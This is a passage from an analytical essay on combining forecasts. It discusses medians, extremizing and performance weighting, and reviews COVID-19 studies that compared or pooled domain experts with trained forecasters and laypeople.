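Medians are popular because one absurd forecast can't move them far. Ray and colleagues found that the equally weighted mean and median had similar scores most of the time, but the mean occasionally failed badly. This generally happened when a team submitted an extreme forecast, as happened with forecasts of deaths in Ohio in February 2021 after a spike in the reported data.

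In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) analysed 15,455 forecasting contests from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The crowd's median forecast rarely beat every participant (odds of 0.026), and the mean did so even less often (0.015). The mean does better in other datasets, and Wang and colleagues report little consensus on which is more accurate.

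In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (April 2026), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has run expert panels for decades, gives a more drastic warning about averages. He argues that errors in experts' point forecasts, or single best guesses of a quantity, have very fat tails. Human height is thin-tailed, so one more person hardly changes the average of a large sample, but when the tails are fat enough, huge values turn up so often that the average never settles. Adding experts could then make the pool worse. Cooke concludes that analysts should never combine point forecasts and should combine experts' probability distributions instead.

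*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that, across 40 panels with 698 experts, the average of the experts' best guesses missed by a mean of about 23,000 times the true value. That mean depends heavily on a few quantities whose true values were tiny, including one where the average guess was off by eight orders of magnitude. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used a geometric mean, which a few outliers can't dominate, on 49 panels. By that measure, averaging best guesses produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result.

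In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true number, 200. Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges, instead of the distributions themselves, can give a confident range that the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6.

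The claim that larger panels do worse rests on weaker evidence. Cooke's running averages combine errors from many different questions, so their failure to settle doesn't show what would happen if more experts answered the same question. Larger panels tended to have larger errors, but they were also answering different questions. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, which covers over 169,000 estimates in 73 datasets, found milder tails. Most datasets had a shape between the normal and double-exponential distributions, or close to that range. Distributions of this kind have a finite variance, so averages of independent draws do settle. The paper suggests averaging the mean and the median.

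Cooke's warning applies to open-ended quantities, such as case counts, costs and the number of years until an event, but not to probabilities, because they lie between 0 and 1.

### Why an average of probabilities is too cautious

A linear pool, or weighted average of probabilities, has a different flaw. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that if forecasters are perfectly calibrated but do not always agree, any weighted average of their forecasts is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate.

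Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any evidence comes in. The experts see one clue and the trained forecasters see another. Each clue points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other, so each group forecasts either 0.7 or 0.3. When both forecast 0.7, their average is also 0.7. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, and events to which the average gives 70% happen about 84.5% of the time. When the clues conflict, the average is 0.5, which is correct. If both groups had seen the same clue, an average of 0.7 would also have been correct.

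Extremizing corrects the underconfidence by pushing the average away from the base rate. A common method converts probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), averages them and multiplies the average by a factor. A forecast of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85. In this example, the right factor is 2 if the clues are independent, 1 if they are the same, and somewhere between if they partly overlap.

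| Rule | Brier score with independent clues | Brier score with the same clue |
|---|---|---|
| Either group alone | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Plain average | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| Extremized with a factor of 2 | 0.181 | 0.231 |

Extremizing increases the pool's advantage over either group from 0.017 to 0.029 when the clues are independent, but makes the pool worse than either group when a clue is shared.

Extremizing should move the average forecast away from the base rate, rather than away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar consider a place where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Many extremizing rules would move this toward zero because it is below 50%, but it should move up because the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual. If two forecasters each reached 30% from independent evidence, the combined forecast should be 42%. Doubling the log-odds without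 allowing for the base rate would give 16%. For rare events, the usual rule can therefore produce a forecast below the base rate even when both forecasters think the event is more likely than usual.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* identifies a further source of underconfidence. Someone who should say 95% can err upward by at most five points but downward by much more, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. Using the median avoids this effect, but not the underconfidence that arises when forecasters hold evidence they haven't shared. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method.

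Making the combined forecast more extreme than the average isn't always right. Satopää and Ungar's proof assumes calibrated forecasters, and if the individuals are overconfident, their average may already be extreme enough or too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose, 2017) therefore examines when to "anti-extremize", or make the combined forecast less extreme than the average.

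A fair test extremizes each group's own pool as well as the mixed one, with factors chosen on a separate set of questions.

### Estimating how much evidence the groups share

Satopää and colleagues built a model to replace guesswork about how far to extremize. They assume there are many small pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative, and that the event happens if they add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the total of some fraction of the pieces, and any two forecasters' pieces partly overlap. The smaller the overlap, the more extreme the combined forecast should be.

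For two forecasters who both say 0.7 and who each see 10% of the evidence, the model's formula gives 0.70 if they see the same pieces, 0.76 if half of what each sees is shared, and 0.87 if none is. (The last figure isn't exactly 0.845 because the model treats evidence as parts of a sum, not as separate clues about the answer.)

They tested a simple version on 123 events that 44 superforecasters had forecast. Averaging probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, averaging log-odds gave 0.128, and the model gave 0.123. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.152. The improvement is encouraging but modest, and the test used only superforecasters' forecasts.

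They also note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because the members know a lot and share it with each other. Adding outside experts with different evidence would presumably require more extremizing. If so, applying the same factor to every pool would put the mixed pool at a disadvantage.

As with the coin tosses described earlier, you can't tell from matching forecasts how much evidence the forecasters share. The simple version estimates overlap from how similar the forecasts on a question are, so it can overestimate the overlap when people reach similar forecasts from independent evidence. It also assumes that every pair of forecasters shares the same amount of evidence, but in a mixed pool, two epidemiologists probably share more than an epidemiologist and a generalist. Estimating separate overlaps would require the same people to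 have answered many questions.

### Weighting people by their test results

Cooke's classical model, from the 1980s, weights individuals by how well they do on a test. Experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a set of quantities from their own field (about 14 on average) whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. The model scores experts on statistical accuracy (whether the true values fall in each part of their ranges about as often as they should) and informativeness (how narrow their ranges are). It then uses these scores to weight their distributions on the questions of interest.

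Cooke and colleagues tested performance weighting on 49 panels with 530 experts in total. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. Most of the improvement came from narrower ranges, while statistical accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on a scale where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. The advantage was greatest in panels where the method gave all the weight to one expert, so it is weak evidence for pooling forecasts.

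To address critics' concern that a high score on a dozen questions might be luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. The real differences between experts were far larger than chance would produce. This is good evidence that skill persists from one test question to the next, but the questions all came from the same field and the same sitting, so it doesn't show that someone who gives good ranges for last year's contamination figures will also forecast next year's policy well. These panels also don't compare experts with trained forecasters, though an organiser could give both groups the same test and use the scores to set the weights.

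### Small selected crowds

A simpler way to use track records is to rank people by recent accuracy, keep the top five or so, and average their forecasts with equal weights. Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed this in a 2014 paper on "select crowds" and found that it worked well across a wide range of simulations and existing datasets. It avoids relying on the apparent best forecaster alone or estimating precise weights. In a mixed pool, it would also make it irrelevant whether someone was a domain expert or a trained forecaster, since anyone with a good enough record could be selected.

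Weighting forecasters by past accuracy requires records long enough to separate skill from luck. Suppose forecasters' true average Brier scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck on each question adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 questions, only about 44% of a top scorer's apparent advantage would carry over to new questions, compared with about 80% after 100. Gaps in the records are also a problem. In Europe, roughly half the COVID-19 models covered only a few countries, so when Ray and colleagues selected ten models, they often had only a handful of forecasts for any one country.

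Selecting on accuracy alone can also fill the crowd with people who make the same mistakes. If everyone is equally accurate and errors correlate at 0.6 within groups and 0.4 between them, the average forecast of five people from one group has 16% more squared error than the average of three from one group and two from the other. To match the mixed five, each member of the single-group five would need about 14% less squared error. Darden's *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*, a business-school summary of research on crowds, advises choosing experts on their track record while also seeking a diverse range of forecasts.

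## COVID-19 era panels that pooled experts with trained forecasters

Researchers have rarely scored pooled forecasts from domain experts and trained forecasters, and most who did were forecasting infectious diseases. The closest to a fair test is a 2020 panel on COVID-19 vaccines, which compared a mixed pool with separate pools of each group on the same questions. The mixed pool ranked ahead of both, but the panel covered only six questions, and the mixed pool led the trained forecasters by less than half a place in the rankings.

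### The 2020 vaccine panel

In June 2020, neither the United States nor the European Union had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, and there was little precedent for predicting when they would. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu's *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, a June 2021 preprint, reports the forecasts of ten experts and eleven trained forecasters. The experts had trained in fields such as virology and microbiology, had several years of research experience, and were following the work on COVID-19, but they didn't need a forecasting record. The trained forecasters, who didn't need to know any biology, were in the top 1% of about 15,000 Metaculus users by the site's points system and had forecast there consistently for at least a year.

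In four monthly surveys, the panel answered 26 questions, such as when a vaccine would be approved, how well it would work, and how many candidates would be in human trials by August. For each question, participants built a probability distribution on Metaculus by combining up to five bell-shaped curves. About halfway through each survey, they saw the pooled forecast and could revise their own, so the experts' and trained forecasters' predictions were not fully independent.

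The mixed pool was a linear pool that weighted every participant equally. McAndrew and colleagues gave each forecast a log score. They ranked all the forecasts on a question from worst to best, including those of the three pools, and divided each rank by the number of entries. Among 20 entries, the worst gets 0.05 and the best gets 1.

| Forecast | Mean scaled rank | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
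| Trained forecasters' pool | 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Experts' pool | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.73 |
| Individual trained forecasters | 0.56 | 0.18 to 0.94 |
| Individual experts | 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.98 |

With 20 entries, the average rank is 0.525 and one place equals 0.05. The mixed pool therefore finished about one place above the middle, the forecasters' pool slightly less than one place above it, and the experts' pool almost exactly in the middle.

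The intervals seem to show how much the ranks varied, not how uncertain the means are, because 0.18 to 0.94 would be far too wide for the mean of all the individual forecasters' ranks. Judging by this spread, the mean rank of the forecasters' pool has a standard error of about 0.05, more than twice the difference between the two pools' means. The data are therefore compatible with the mixed pool being slightly better than the forecasters' pool, slightly worse, or the same.

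Ranks also ignore margins, so a forecast drops one place whether it narrowly loses to another or gave almost no probability to the truth. This hides much of the benefit of pooling. By rank, the trained forecasters' pool did no better than its average member, although its log scores can't have been worse than the average of its members' scores.

The mixed pool looks the most consistent by rank. It finished in the top half on five of the six questions, while each single-group pool did so on three. The middle half of its ranks ran from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.48 to 0.67 for the forecasters' pool and 0.37 to 0.67 for the experts' pool. But this advantage also depends on the measure, because the forecasters' pool was the most consistent in log scores. The middle half of its scores ran from 1.24 to 2.90, compared with 0.98 to 2.96 for the mixed pool and 0.65 to 3.07 for the experts' pool.

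The mixed pool was also about twice the size of either group alone, with an average of six experts and eight trained forecasters in each survey. McAndrew and colleagues did not compare panels of equal size. McAndrew's slides, *Consensus probabilistic predictions of the timing, efficacy, and safety*, list eight experts and nine forecasters in June but three experts and nine forecasters in September. Everyone counted equally, so the experts' share of the total weight fell from almost half to a quarter. Forecasters also sometimes submitted more forecasts per person. In August, six of them submitted 106, including revisions, while five experts submitted 47.

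### From six resolved questions to fifteen

Only six of the 26 questions had answers when the preprint appeared. Many of the others asked about a vaccine approved through the standard process, but regulators had so far used only the emergency route. McAndrew and colleagues wrote that these questions would never have an answer. Eleven weeks later, on 23 August 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine full approval.

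The journal version, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (2022), therefore scores fifteen questions, two and a half times as many as the earlier analysis, and reports little difference in accuracy between the three pools. The mixed pool's small earlier lead did not grow into a notable difference.

Both versions also fit a regression to the log scores that allows for some questions being harder than others. Individual trained forecasters had the highest average score, followed by the pools and then individual experts, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the journal version, which uses 234 scores, the source of a score (forecaster, expert or pool) explains 0.5% of the variation. Together, source and question explain 43%. The regression puts all the pools in one category, so even with far more data it couldn't have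 shown that the mixed pool was better than the other two.

The fifteen questions also amount to fewer than fifteen independent tests, because one vaccine determined the answers to eleven of them. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the first to report an efficacy above 70%, the first to get emergency authorization in the US and the first to get full approval. A group that happened to be optimistic about the first successful vaccine would have scored well on most of the questions.

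### Which group led, and where the mixed pool could gain

Of the preprint's six questions, the trained forecasters' pool did better on three and the experts' pool did better on the other three. The trained forecasters' pool did better on both questions about efficacy and on the number of vaccine candidates in human trials. The experts' pool did better on both questions about when a vaccine would be approved and on when a treatment would first be shown to improve survival.

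Two equally good groups would split six questions evenly 31% of the time by chance, more often than any other result, so this split doesn't need a special explanation, such as the experts knowing how quickly trials were moving. Still, a mixed pool could come out ahead of both groups only if each group did better on some of the questions, as happened here.

On any one question, the mixed pool's density at the true answer t is

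m(t) = w·e(t) + (1 − w)·f(t),

where e and f are the densities of the experts' and forecasters' pools and w is the experts' share of the panel. This is an average, so it lies between e(t) and f(t), and its logarithm lies between theirs. Suppose the experts' pool gives the true month a 30% chance and the forecasters' pool gives it 10%. With eight experts and nine forecasters, the mixed pool gives it about 19%. The log scores are −1.20 for the experts, −2.30 for the forecasters and −1.64 for the mix.

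Suppose the groups are the same size and swap probabilities on a second question. The mixed pool gives the correct outcome a 20% probability both times and averages −1.61, while each group averages −1.75. The mixed pool's average is 0.14 better than either group's, although it beats only one group on each question.

The log score also limits how far the mixed pool can fall behind the better group. If that group has half the weight, the mixed pool keeps at least half of the density the group gave to the true outcome, so its score falls short by at most log 2, or 0.69, however bad the other group's forecasts are. For a group with a quarter of the weight, like the experts in September, the limit is log 4, or 1.39. This protects someone who doesn't know which group to trust, and it partly explains why the mixed pool's ranks were so steady.

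Some of the panel's reported results follow from the same arithmetic. McAndrew and colleagues found that a linear pool never had the highest or lowest score on a question. An average of densities can't be higher than its highest member or lower than its lowest, so this would have happened with any panel.

The preprint reports that the mixed pool was more accurate than both single-group pools on one of the six questions. That is impossible if all three were equally weighted linear pools of the same people's forecasts. The journal version keeps this exception and attributes it to a question on which some experts did very badly, but bad expert forecasts could not have made the mixed pool more accurate than both single-group pools. The journal version still gives the fraction as one in six, although it scores fifteen questions, so the sentence may be left over from the preprint.

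Such a result could have arisen innocently if the three pools used forecasts from different times, since people kept revising them. It could also have arisen if the comparison on that question was with the average score of each group's members, because a few terrible forecasts worsen that average much more than they worsen the score of the group's pool. Either way, the result isn't evidence that mixing the groups produced a forecast better than both on a single question.

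### Both groups expected a slow and mediocre vaccine

The panel's largest errors were ones that mixing could not correct. These are the mixed pool's medians on some of the resolved questions:

| Question | Survey | Mixed pool's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment shown to improve survival | June | March 2021 | 17 July 2020 |
| First vaccine with at least 70% efficacy | June | 13 August 2021 | 10 December 2020 |
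| First vaccine approval in the US or EU | June | May 2021 | 21 December 2020 |
| First emergency authorization in the US | September | January 2021 | 10 December 2020 |
| First full approval in the US | September | October 2021 | 23 August 2021 |
| Efficacy of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine | June | 55% | 61% |
| Efficacy of the first vaccine with emergency authorization | August | 50% | 95% |

Every median is too pessimistic. Some are close, especially in September, when the first authorization was less than three months away, but others are far off. In June the pool gave only a 12% chance that any vaccine would show 70% efficacy by the date when one did. The first effective treatment, the steroid dexamethasone, arrived at the early end of the pool's distribution, at the 6th percentile.

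The panel also expected a vaccine authorized in an emergency to be less effective (median forecast 50%) than one approved through the standard process (66%). It gave a 51% chance that the emergency vaccine's efficacy would be 50% or lower, although 50% was the minimum the FDA had said it would accept. The same vaccine was the first to be authorized for emergency use and the first to get standard approval, and its efficacy was 95%.

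McAndrew and colleagues conclude that both the experts and the trained forecasters underestimated how quickly the vaccines would be developed and how effective they would be. They suggest that, with so little data, people relied on the timelines of earlier vaccines. If so, both groups were biased by the same history, and combining their forecasts can't remove a bias they share. The experts' lead on the approval questions means only that their pooled forecast gave more probability density to the correct date, perhaps because their estimates were earlier or more spread out.

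People outside the panel made the same mistake. In May 2020, Good Judgment's professional forecasters gave a 9% chance to a widely available vaccine before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). Tens of millions of Americans had received a vaccine by then. Vaccine experts were no more hopeful in a survey by Patrick Kane and Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University, described by Carnegie Mellon University. They generally saw the summer of 2021 as the best case for a publicly available vaccine and thought it might take until 2022. They also gave a 4 in 10 chance that the first large field study would fail to report efficacy.

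These surveys used different questions, so we can't tell from them which group was closer. They do make it less likely that the panel's pessimism came from an unlucky choice of 21 people. On the most important forecasting question of 2020, adding superforecasters to a panel of vaccine researchers would probably have made the panel larger but still wrong in the same direction.

Some panelists saw reasons to expect quick approval. One wrote on 16 June that "pressure on the FDA to approve something will be enormous". But participants commented on only about 12% of their forecasts, so the others had few arguments to consider alongside the numbers.

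### The Johns Hopkins and Hypermind contest

A much larger contest had brought the two groups together before the pandemic. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the forecasting company Hypermind ran it from January 2019 to March 2020. The 562 volunteers forecast the answers to 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many cases an outbreak would cause or how many US states would have high levels of flu. Each question had between two and six possible answers.

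The organizers recruited mainly through newsletters and professional networks in public health. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the participants, and another 15% worked in other health-related fields. Hypermind also invited forecasters whom it had vetted over several years in its prediction market on politics and business. Of the 132 Hypermind forecasters who took part, 11 reported a professional background in health.

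Across the whole crowd, individuals averaged a Brier score of 0.466 on the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters were invited. That is no better than chance, since giving every answer the same probability would have earned 0.465. The contest used a version of the score for questions with several answers, with partial credit for near misses on numerical ranges, so these figures aren't comparable with yes/no Brier scores.

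| Forecast | Brier score | Individuals who beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean individual | 0.466 | |
| Plain average of everyone's forecasts | 0.331 | 6 |
| Plain average of the most recent 30% | 0.276 | 3 |
| Full algorithm | 0.245 | 0 |

The full algorithm gave more weight to people who updated often and had good records, kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts, averaged them, and then extremized the result. About 60% of the total improvement came from plain averaging, 25% from dropping old forecasts, and the rest from weighting and extremizing.

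No individual beat the final forecast, which is impressive, but a mixed crowd would probably achieve this even if either the experts or the trained forecasters contributed nothing. The published results do not compare the final forecast with the same algorithm applied to the health professionals alone and to the vetted forecasters alone, so they don't show whether combining the groups helped.

They do include the make-up of the top ten participants. Four were public-health professionals, three had other health backgrounds, and three were vetted forecasters with no health background. Five of the ten were vetted forecasters. Combining these figures with the make-up of the whole crowd gives approximate success rates:

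| | Vetted by Hypermind | Not vetted |
|---|---|---|
| Health background | 2 of 11 in the top ten | 5 of about 377 |
| No health background | 3 of 121 | 0 of about 53 |

The vetted generalists were about twice as likely as the unvetted health professionals to reach the top ten (2.5% against 1.3%), and people with both qualifications were far more likely than either group (18%). The winner was one of only five public-health professionals whom Hypermind had vetted. These rates are based on only a handful of people. The leaderboard also rewarded activity, because participants earned points whenever they beat the median on a question they entered. Experienced forecasters may have entered more questions or updated more often.

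The 3% advantage for trained forecasters and the still better results of people who were both experts and experienced forecasters, both mentioned earlier, come from a later, unpublished analysis of this contest. Leech and Yagudin learned of the analysis from Emile Servan-Schreiber of Hypermind. In their later article for IFP, they cite a talk by Hypermind and describe 217 forecasting problems, but the contest had 61 questions with 217 possible answers in total.

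They also note that these experts had volunteered for a forecasting contest. Experts who volunteer to estimate case counts are probably better at it than those a researcher has to persuade, so the trained forecasters' advantage over typical experts could be larger than 3%.

The 3% figure compares the two groups separately, but it can help estimate how a mixed pool might have done. If each group's average forecast scored around 0.25, a 3% advantage would be about 0.0075. As shown earlier, a plain average of the two beats the better group when the mean squared gap between their forecasts is more than twice the difference in their scores, which is 0.015 here. With four possible answers and an ordinary Brier score, the forecasts would need to differ by just over 6 percentage points on each answer. If they differed by 10 points, the mixed pool would beat the trained forecasters by about 0.006,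 or 2.5%.

Two crowds could plausibly differ by that much, particularly early in an outbreak, so the mixed pool may well have beaten both groups in this contest by a small margin. But this inference rests on one unpublished figure, and the groups' forecasts could equally have differed by 3 points, which would have left the trained forecasters ahead. Anyone with the contest's data could check this by computing three averages.

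### Two forecasting platforms and a set of models in 2021

From January to June 2021, another project collected forecasts about COVID-19 in the US from Metaculus and from Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment Inc.'s public website. *Aggregating Human Judgment Probabilistic Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Transmission* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) pooled 2,021 forecasts by 404 people on 33 questions about cases, hospitalizations, deaths, vaccinations and variants.

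This pool was mixed largely in name. The organizers invited every subscriber to the two sites, so most participants were members of the public interested in forecasting, and few may have had the records that the vaccine panel required. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) report in *Chimeric forecasting*, a study of the same surveys, that they invited 16 infectious disease experts to take part on Metaculus. Even if all 16 accepted, they made up only 4% of the participants, though they could have been up to about a fifth of the participants on questions that only Metaculus users answered.

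Neither study reports separate results for experts and other participants, and Codi and colleagues left comparing the two platforms to future work. The surveys therefore can't show whether the experts improved the pooled forecasts. The experts had only 4% of the weight, so they could hardly have changed the result.

Codi and colleagues averaged people's quantiles, whereas the vaccine panel averaged their densities. To get the pool's median, for example, they averaged everyone's medians. A quantile average can beat both groups on a single question when their forecasts bracket the truth, but a linear pool of densities can never beat both on the log score.

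Codi and colleagues found that the pool's median was closer to the truth than 62% of individual forecasts, and 75% of those about deaths. They also compared it with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combination of computational models. The human pool was more accurate on three of six forecasts of weekly cases and four of six forecasts of weekly deaths. Its average error was 33.5% for cases and 7% for deaths, compared with 32.8% and 10% for the models. Twelve forecasts are too few to show which method is more accurate, but in this sample a crowd of volunteers did about as well as a combination of up to 48 models.

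McAndrew, Codi and colleagues then combined the human forecasts with the models' forecasts in what they called a chimeric ensemble. They evaluated it with the weighted interval score, which is lower, and therefore better, when a forecast's ranges are narrow and contain the outcome. Adding the human forecasts improved the models' forecasts of cases, but it made little difference to their forecasts of deaths or made them worse.

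This is almost the opposite of what Codi and colleagues' figures suggest, since the human crowd did better than the models on deaths and slightly worse on cases. Codi and colleagues measured the error of the median, while the chimeric study scored the whole distribution and used only forecasts that people had submitted by the models' deadline.

The human and model medians were on the same side of the truth in all six surveys for cases, and on opposite sides in only one for deaths. Averaging the two medians could therefore beat both on at most one of the twelve forecasts. Most of any improvement over the models had to come from human forecasts that were closer to the truth or from better ranges around the median. For cases, the chimeric ensemble roughly matched or beat the models in every survey, and beat the human ensemble in all but one.

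The size of the improvement is hard to judge. People had skipped 71% of the forecasts they could have made by the deadline, compared with 34% for the models, so McAndrew, Codi and colleagues had to estimate the missing forecasts. They tried five ways of doing this under each of two rules for whom to include, and the best of the ten combinations lowered the average score for cases by 8,624. But scores for cases depend heavily on how many cases there are. In Codi and colleagues' analysis, the human pool's score fell from 138,160 in the first survey, in January, to 730 in the last, so January alone could account for most of an average gain of that size.

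A simpler version, which used only forecasters and models with no missing forecasts and weighted them equally, lowered the average by about 2,800. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues consider this some of their best evidence that human judgment can add to models, since it didn't depend on how they filled in missing forecasts. The study covered only twelve targets, in a period when cases and deaths were mostly falling, and they present it as a source of hypotheses. Weighting by past performance helped in some versions and hurt in others, which is unsurprising because there were never more than five earlier surveys to base the weights on.

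## Epidemic forecasts by experts and non-experts compared side by side

Most studies of epidemic forecasting scored experts and non-experts separately, or scored only experts, and never pooled their forecasts. These studies are still useful because whether a plain average beats the better group depends on how much the groups differ in accuracy and how often they err in the same direction. But most of the non-experts were members of the public or volunteers, and few had been selected for their forecasting records.

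### US modelers and the Metaculus community

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of infectious-disease modelers. The surveys began in February 2020, before any large computational model of the US epidemic was public. Forty-one modelers took part, 15 to 22 in any one week. They answered 73 questions, 48 of which had measurable answers, and McAndrew and Reich combined their forecasts in an equally weighted linear pool.

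Each week the modelers forecast how many confirmed cases the US would have by that Sunday. In the first four surveys, the median of their pooled forecast was too low by an average of 51%. Over the next nine, the average difference was 2.5%, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average. Across five surveys, the pooled median for deaths by the end of 2020 ranged from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, below the actual count of 336,802.

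The surveys included no non-experts. McAndrew and Reich compared the modelers with an artificial "unskilled forecaster", which on many questions spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest answers any expert gave. The median expert was worse than this benchmark at predicting cases in each of the first five surveys. The pooled forecast ranked in the top half of its members' forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, but doing better than a typical member did not require much accuracy.

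Other people soon compared the modelers with Metaculus users. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts*, a forum post, discusses a March survey in which 18 experts forecast an average of about 20,000 US cases, when the actual number was 122,653. Only three of the experts' 80% ranges contained the outcome, and the post at first argued that about 14 should have. Daniel Filan objected that people's errors on a single question are often correlated. If several people each give a central 80% range for the roll of a 100-sided die, they should all say 10 to 90, so they will all be right or all be wrong. The 15 experts' misses are therefore closer to one failure than to 15 separate ones. The experts and Metaculus users had answered different questions, so the post could not compare them directly.

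Starting with the tenth survey, in April, Metaculus gave its users 30 hours to answer up to eight questions a week, and the researchers sent the same questions to the experts. Anyone could join the site, so its users were people interested in forecasting, many of them presumably practised, but they had not been selected for their scores.

The experts did better on three of the five scored questions from the first joint survey, and an early informal verdict gave them a small advantage. Metaculus then did better on all four scored questions from later surveys, which reversed the verdict. One of the experts' three wins was also on a question whose wording left users unsure which day's figure would count. Without it, Metaculus reports average Brier scores of 0.30 for its users and 0.66 for the experts on four questions about ranges of case numbers, on a scale from 0 to 2. (Its two tables disagree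 about one of the experts' scores, but not by enough to matter.)

For four other questions, Metaculus published both groups' medians, which makes it possible to work out how their plain average would have done:

| Question and outcome | Experts' median | Metaculus median | Experts' error | Metaculus error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths: 72,527 | 69,945 | 63,700 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
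| Illinois deaths: 3,349 | 2,784 | 2,570 | 16.9% | 23.3% | 20.1% |
| Louisiana deaths: 2,267 | 2,814 | 2,200 | 24.1% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| Daily cases in Georgia: 659 | 1,044 | 702 | 58.4% | 6.5% | 32.5% |
| Mean | | | 25.8% | 11.2% | 17.7% |

Averaging the expert and Metaculus medians would have been less accurate than using Metaculus alone. The two medians fell on opposite sides of the actual value only in Louisiana, where the experts' error was eight times that of Metaculus. When medians fall on opposite sides, their average is more accurate than both only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

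The result for Georgia is unfair to the experts. McAndrew and Reich asked them for one forecast in case the state loosened its restrictions and another in case it did not. The 1,044 was their forecast for loosening, but McAndrew and Reich judged the other scenario closer to what happened, because the state extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk. The experts' forecast for that scenario was 487, which differs from Metaculus's figure for the outcome by 26%. Using it would reduce the experts' mean error to 17.7% and the average's to 12.1%, close to Metaculus's 11.2%, so most of the average's apparent disadvantage comes from one disputable forecast.

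Pooling looks worse on the questions about ranges of case numbers. Metaculus gave the correct range a 43% probability on one question and 63% on another, while the experts gave it 27% and 24%. A plain average would beat Metaculus's Brier score only if the squared gap between the two forecasts were more than 0.40 on the first question and 0.98 on the second. The published scores imply that it was at most about 0.37 on both, however the groups divided their remaining probability among the other ranges.

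Metaculus was more accurate than the experts on questions about the next few weeks. In early May, both groups also forecast US deaths by the end of the year, as Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The experts' median was 256,000 and Metaculus's was 197,000. Both were far too low, but the experts' was closer.

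### British experts and laypeople

Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK laypeople in April 2020. They found the experts through social media and counted anyone working as an epidemiologist, statistician, mathematical modeler, virologist or clinician. The experts included 65 statisticians, the largest group, and only 19 epidemiologists. The laypeople came from two commercial survey panels and had no particular experience of forecasting. Some struggled with the instructions, so the main comparison uses the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

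| Outcome by the end of 2020 | Actual or later estimate | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts were closer on all four questions, but both groups greatly underestimated the number of deaths. Participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, and the numerate laypeople's contained 0.7.

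On every question, averaging the experts' median with the numerate laypeople's would have produced a less accurate forecast than the experts' median alone. On the first three, both medians were on the same side of the true value, so their errors would not have cancelled out. On the UK fatality rate, the medians were on opposite sides of the true value, but the laypeople's missed by eight times as much as the experts'. The average would have been 19.75, further off than the experts' 9.5.

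Pooling whole distributions might have done better. Recchia and colleagues averaged each group's ranges into one distribution and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. This score amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the number be at most x?", so the earlier algebra for squared error applies. The two groups' errors can't be negatively correlated, for the same reason as on yes/no questions, so a plain average can't beat the better group if the worse group's score is at least three times as high.

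The numerate laypeople's score (higher is worse) was 3.6 times the experts' on the worldwide fatality rate and 5.9 times on the UK rate, so giving both groups equal weight would have produced worse forecasts than the experts' alone. But the laypeople's score was only 29% higher on deaths and 11% higher on infections. A mixed pool would have beaten the experts if the correlation between the two groups' errors was below about 0.75 on deaths and 0.90 on infections, which is quite possible.

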